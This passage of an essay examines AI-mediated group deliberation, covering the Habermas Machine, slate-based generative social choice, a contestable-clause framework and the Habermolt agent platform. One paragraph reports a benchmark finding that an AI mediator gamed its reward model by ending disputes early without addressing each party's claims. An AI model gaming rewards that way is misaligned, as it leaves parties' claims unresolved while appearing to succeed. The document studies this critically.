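It is less clear whose strategy this is. Monti argues that language models are "linguistic machines" and can't be communicative agents, because their text doesn't come from experience of the world, relations with peers or an inner life that could make it sincere. If he is right, the only person asserting the claim about deposits in a group statement is the neighbour who first wrote it. A machine with no aims of its own also can't act strategically in the full sense, so the aim must belong to the people who build or run it. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes strategic action as the will to impose a specific position. DeepMind's researchers had no such position, so they weren't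 acting strategically in that narrower sense, but they did choose texts to win endorsement.

For Habermas, approval of a norm has force because people have first had the chance to test the reasons for it. His principle, as Monti quotes it, is that a norm is valid only if everyone approves or could approve of it "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". Maximizing approval can look like a way to satisfy this principle, but if a system selects a text because people will approve of it, their approval is weaker evidence that its reasons would survive a challenge.

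Human mediators have a version of this problem too. Mamo points out in *Habermas, AI, and more* that some classic texts on dispute resolution present empathy and listening both as preconditions of mutual understanding and as techniques for satisfying interests efficiently. A mediator who listens patiently in order to get a settlement is partly building understanding and partly using a technique. The parties can at least ask a human mediator to explain the reasons for a proposal.

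Participants' critiques bring the machine somewhat closer to communicative action. Marta can write that deposits don't cover the hallways, and the model will revise the statement with her objection in its input. But nobody has to answer her, and the neighbour who made the claim will see her point only if the winning revision includes it. Good objections and groundless complaints go through the same procedure, so her correction can be left out if most members would prefer the statement without it. An experimenter could test whether reasons matter by requesting the same change with a sound reason, a false reason or no reason, and checking whether the revisions differ.

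### Agreement without argument

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but worries that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality.

The nature of the agreement matters because people can endorse the same sentence for incompatible reasons. A dog-lover may support the six-month trial because he expects it to succeed, while Marta supports it because she expects it to fail and settle the matter. Their endorsement scores would look the same. Negotiators often reach useful agreements without shared reasons, but shared reasons matter more when the agreement is supposed to get its authority from the reasoning behind it. The other two problems are harder to test with the existing experiments, which measured how much people liked a statement but not whether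 it respected moral commitments they would refuse to trade away.

Mediators can also produce shallow agreement. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators in legal disputes, describes a "Short-cut Resolution", in which the mediator exploits the reward model by ending the dialogue early without fully addressing every party's claims. This mediator scored better on a measure that rewarded using fewer turns, and the problem showed up only on a measure that tracked each party separately. The Habermas Machine runs a fixed number of rounds, so it can't stop early, but it can still leave out a claim if the statement can win without it.

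Palomo Hernández argues in more detail that this process is not deliberative. Participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never defend a view to their peers or hear a reply. DeepMind's researchers don't dispute his description of the process. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues defend the privacy, arguing that people who don't meet are free from the wish to look good in front of others and may be more open about what they think. That is a reason to use the method, but participants still don't argue with each other.

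Palomo Hernández goes further and says that argument between peers can't explain why participants changed their positions, so the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement must explain it. This goes too far, because if one resident writes about her allergies and another changes his mind after reading about them in the group statement, a peer's reason has persuaded him, even though a machine passed it on. The opinion-exposure control gives Palomo Hernández some support, since people who read each other's reasons directly didn't converge. But readers were free to rank the statement last, so "imposition" is an odd word for it.

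He also objects that the designers' idea of fairness is utilitarian, which fits the averaging in the 2022 system but not the Habermas Machine's ranked election. His deeper objection applies to both systems. They take people's preferences as given, but he thinks deliberation should give people room to ask what their preferences ought to be. He allows that the machine may prompt people to reflect on this by themselves.

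### Whether the process can end in disagreement

DeepMind's team named its system the Habermas Machine because Habermas had proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández considers this a misreading and notes that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On this reading, a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but it hasn't failed if they still disagree at the end. The machine, however, fails if it doesn't produce an agreement.

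Tessler and colleagues base their reply on a looser sense of common ground, meaning what people accept rather than what they believe. A statement can therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for a later discussion.

This shows that the machine can express disagreement, but not that it will do so when it should. The reward model learned from comparisons between statements, so its scores have no threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The Schulze method has no such threshold either, so it would still pick a winner if all five residents hated all 16 drafts. Participants' agreement ratings do have a neutral point, so a system could use them to decide when to withhold a statement. But in the 2024 experiments, participants made their final choice between two group statements and could reject both only by rating them low.

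Palomo Hernández also objects that the debate ends with the machine's final statement, although democratic decisions should always stay open to challenge. Tessler and colleagues answer that the machine's outputs are proposals, which participants can criticize, refine and finally approve or reject. This is a good answer if whoever runs the process treats the outputs as proposals, but the software can't enforce that. For example, a landlord could post the winning statement in the lobby as the residents' decision.

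He also criticizes the choice of topics, because a language model and the researchers set the questions instead of letting participants choose them. He concedes that this isn't exactly part of the machine, since groups could bring their own questions. As he acknowledges, his analysis covers only the published design, so it can show what the process leaves out but not how people experience it.

Tessler and colleagues cite participants' reports that help with that last question. Participants rarely reported feeling pressured, and they often said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints. These reports don't answer the objection that nobody argued with anybody, because a person can learn a lot from a summary without having to defend a view.

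### Missing conflict and missing relationships

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports a broader objection by Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that treating deliberation as a technical problem depoliticizes it and cuts out intermediaries. In his own article, Palomo Hernández says that organized groups connect a small discussion to the wider public, and that the machine leaves these groups out entirely.

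Suppose a landlord asks 40 tenants for their opinions, and a mediator concludes in a consensus statement that they would all accept slightly higher rents in return for repairs. A tenants' association might have refused the increase and organized against it. The statement could describe each tenant's views accurately and still weaken the tenants' position, because the landlord can act on it instead of bargaining with them as a group.

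Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms also apply to organized deliberation without AI. A citizens' assembly can bypass a trade union just as a machine can. Selecting statements for endorsement may make the problem worse, though, because a sentence that names an opponent or makes a demand will often reduce approval. Recording the disagreement would help keep the conflict visible, but it wouldn't give the tenants any bargaining power.

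The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra objects in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that deliberation is a social process involving trust, empathy and mutual respect, and that much of its value comes from friction between people. The 2024 experiments didn't measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed, so he says we can't tell whether they came to respect their opponents or just compromised on wording. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

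Tessler and colleagues largely concede the point about relationships. They reply that trust matters more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on the text of a document, and that researchers still have to find out whether a proposal can last without it. They also note that the people who can't get a seat at a face-to-face meeting may far outnumber those who can. As a positive sign, they cite a 2023 study in which people rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. But the participants in that study talked to each other by video, so it can't show that people build trust without talking to each other.

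An AI mediator can make a dispute calmer. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator. The average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly in the other two conditions. The share of disputes that ended in deadlock didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. However, people can become less angry without respecting each other more, and if Sætra is right about friction, some of that anger may have been useful. Asking participants how much they trust and respect the other side, before and after mediation, would test his objection directly.

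### Several statements instead of one

Several designs reduce the pressure to fit everyone into a single text. In the original *Generative Social Choice* paper of 2023, Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed one that returns a slate of statements, each written for an equal share of the participants.

They also define what makes a slate fair. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement represents about $n/k$ people. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement that represents that person. The slate has *balanced justified representation* if there is a way of matching people to statements that leaves no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, no possible statement $\alpha$ and no level $\theta$ such that

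$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \qquad \text{for every } i \in S$$

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members for the guarantee to apply. If some possible statement would capture all 20 people's views "excellently", the slate must include a statement that captures at least one member's views that well. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a list of candidates. But it requires only one member of the group to be well represented, so the other 19 may not be.

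The method builds the slate one statement at a time. It finds the 20 people and the statement for which the lowest rating among the 20 is as high as possible, adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. To see why this works, suppose 20 people had a valid complaint. Just before the method set the first of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the statement they wanted. The statement it chose must have done at least as well for everyone it set aside, including that first person, who therefore has no complaint.

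The number of statements in the slate can determine whether a minority gets one of its own. Suppose six of ten residents want dogs, while Marta and three others don't. With two statements, each has to represent five people. The method first writes "allow dogs" for five of the six supporters. It then groups the remaining supporter with the four opponents, and the statement that best suits the least satisfied of these five is probably the six-month trial. Marta's side is too small to get its own statement. With five statements, each would represent two people, and her side could get two. With one statement, the method becomes the Rawlsian rule that Bakker and colleagues tried in 2022.

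The proof assumes that a language model can predict everyone's ratings perfectly and write the best possible statement for any group. In tests with GPT-4o, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The model was also poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a separate clustering method. There is also a limit on scale, because if each request to the model can cover only an eighth of the participants, a method that always meets the standard may need exponentially many requests. The researchers avoid this by assuming that real opinions have some structure. Random samples are then very likely to be enough, and their size doesn't have to grow with the population.

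In a trial on abortion policy, the opinions of 100 US residents were turned into five statements, which were shown to another 100. Of these, 84 said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This measures how well people thought their own statement fit, but not whether they understood the other four or could accept them.

A slate can also mislead. The 2025 follow-up to *Generative Social Choice* points out that a slate with one statement for a view and one against it gives both equal space, even if one view is far more common. The follow-up therefore requires each opinion's share of the space to match its share of the people. No slate gives the group a single text to sign, so ten residents with two statements would still have to decide whether to let the dogs in.

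### Reporting that a group did not agree

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose tools that would report a group's minimal areas of consensus, its "irreconcilable tensions", and the reasons and emotions behind people's preferences. They argue that a group's will has no exact form that could be measured, so any summary is one reasonable representation among several. They think people should use these summaries as a guide, not as binding decisions.

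Zaghouani would add a "tension" line to each candidate statement that names the unresolved conflict. If Marta's group disagrees about whether a home should be free of animals, the statement has to include that disagreement, even when the members would prefer a smoother version.

A system that can report disagreement may stop looking for agreement too soon. "We disagree about dogs" is accurate, and everyone can endorse it, but the residents already know it. The system would have to judge drafts by how informative they are as well as by approval. Somebody also has to decide how much disagreement is enough to report, and an operator who dislikes a likely compromise could require so much agreement that the group never sees it.

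Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to prompt reflection, summarize and group opinions, and moderate discussions, but leave the conclusions to people. The chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiment played a similar role when it questioned people before they talked to each other. Enríquez and colleagues warn against judging deliberation by user satisfaction, because users may prefer validation to challenge. It is hard for AI to help without influencing the conclusions, since anyone who summarizes thousands of opinions decides which ones matter. This approach also saves much less time than a mediator does, because people still have to argue the issues themselves.

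### Tracing and contesting a sentence

Zaghouani's framework would also let people find out where each clause of a statement came from. It first measures how similar the clause is to each participant's contribution. It then regenerates the clause without a contribution to see what changes, much as Bakker and colleagues left out members' opinions. A participant could ask what their contribution had influenced, or why a clause was included.

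Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, and members of under-represented groups would get extra challenges. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people discussing city transport want vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects, the system offers three other wordings, and the objector picks one. If 20 percent of active participants objected to a statement as a whole, the group would have to reconsider it. A person would review the disputes that the system couldn't settle.

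This comes closer to communicative action than the Habermas Machine's critiques do, because a challenge has to get a response. The framework also replaces endorsement as the only target. With weights that participants' representatives help to set, it picks the statement with the highest value of

$$\alpha \cdot \text{endorsement} + \beta \cdot \text{coverage} + \gamma \cdot \text{diversity} - \delta \cdot \text{erasure}$$

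Coverage measures how well the text reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important critiques. All three depend on similarity of wording and meaning, so a sentence that mentions Marta's concern about allergies only to dismiss it could score well on all of them.

Nobody has tested the framework with participants yet, and it would be slow at large scale. Zaghouani estimates that for 50,000 people, the removal tests alone would take 18 hours and human review more than 24. Tracing also reduces privacy. In a group of five, a clause traced to one contribution may identify its author, and people may stop being frank, though frankness is one of the main reasons to consult them separately.

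### Sending an agent instead

Habermolt, a system by Low and colleagues, removes people from most of the process. Each user's AI agent regularly checks for open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its notes on the user as sufficient. The user may not know about these deliberations. The agents read one another's opinions but don't talk to each other directly. By May 2026, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

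An agent lets someone with two jobs and no free evenings have a say in far more decisions than they could take part in themselves. But on Habermas's account, a person has to stand behind a claim and answer for it, and here the user may not know that their agent has made one. Low and colleagues also suspect that agents may be expressing the models' default views on a topic instead of drawing on what they know about their users. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and agents hosted elsewhere, which probably ran on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar to one another.

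To keep people involved, Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about whichever of their agent's recent actions a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. The user can correct it, and the correction usually updates the agent's notes. But the correction doesn't change what the agent has already said in similar deliberations, so a more active agent leaves more to fix by hand.

Low and colleagues accept that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through reasons, and that Habermolt leaves most of this to the agents. A user might still change their mind after reading a winning statement, but the platform couldn't detect it, because a user who edits an opinion may only be correcting the agent's mistake. Low and colleagues suggest asking users why they made the edit.
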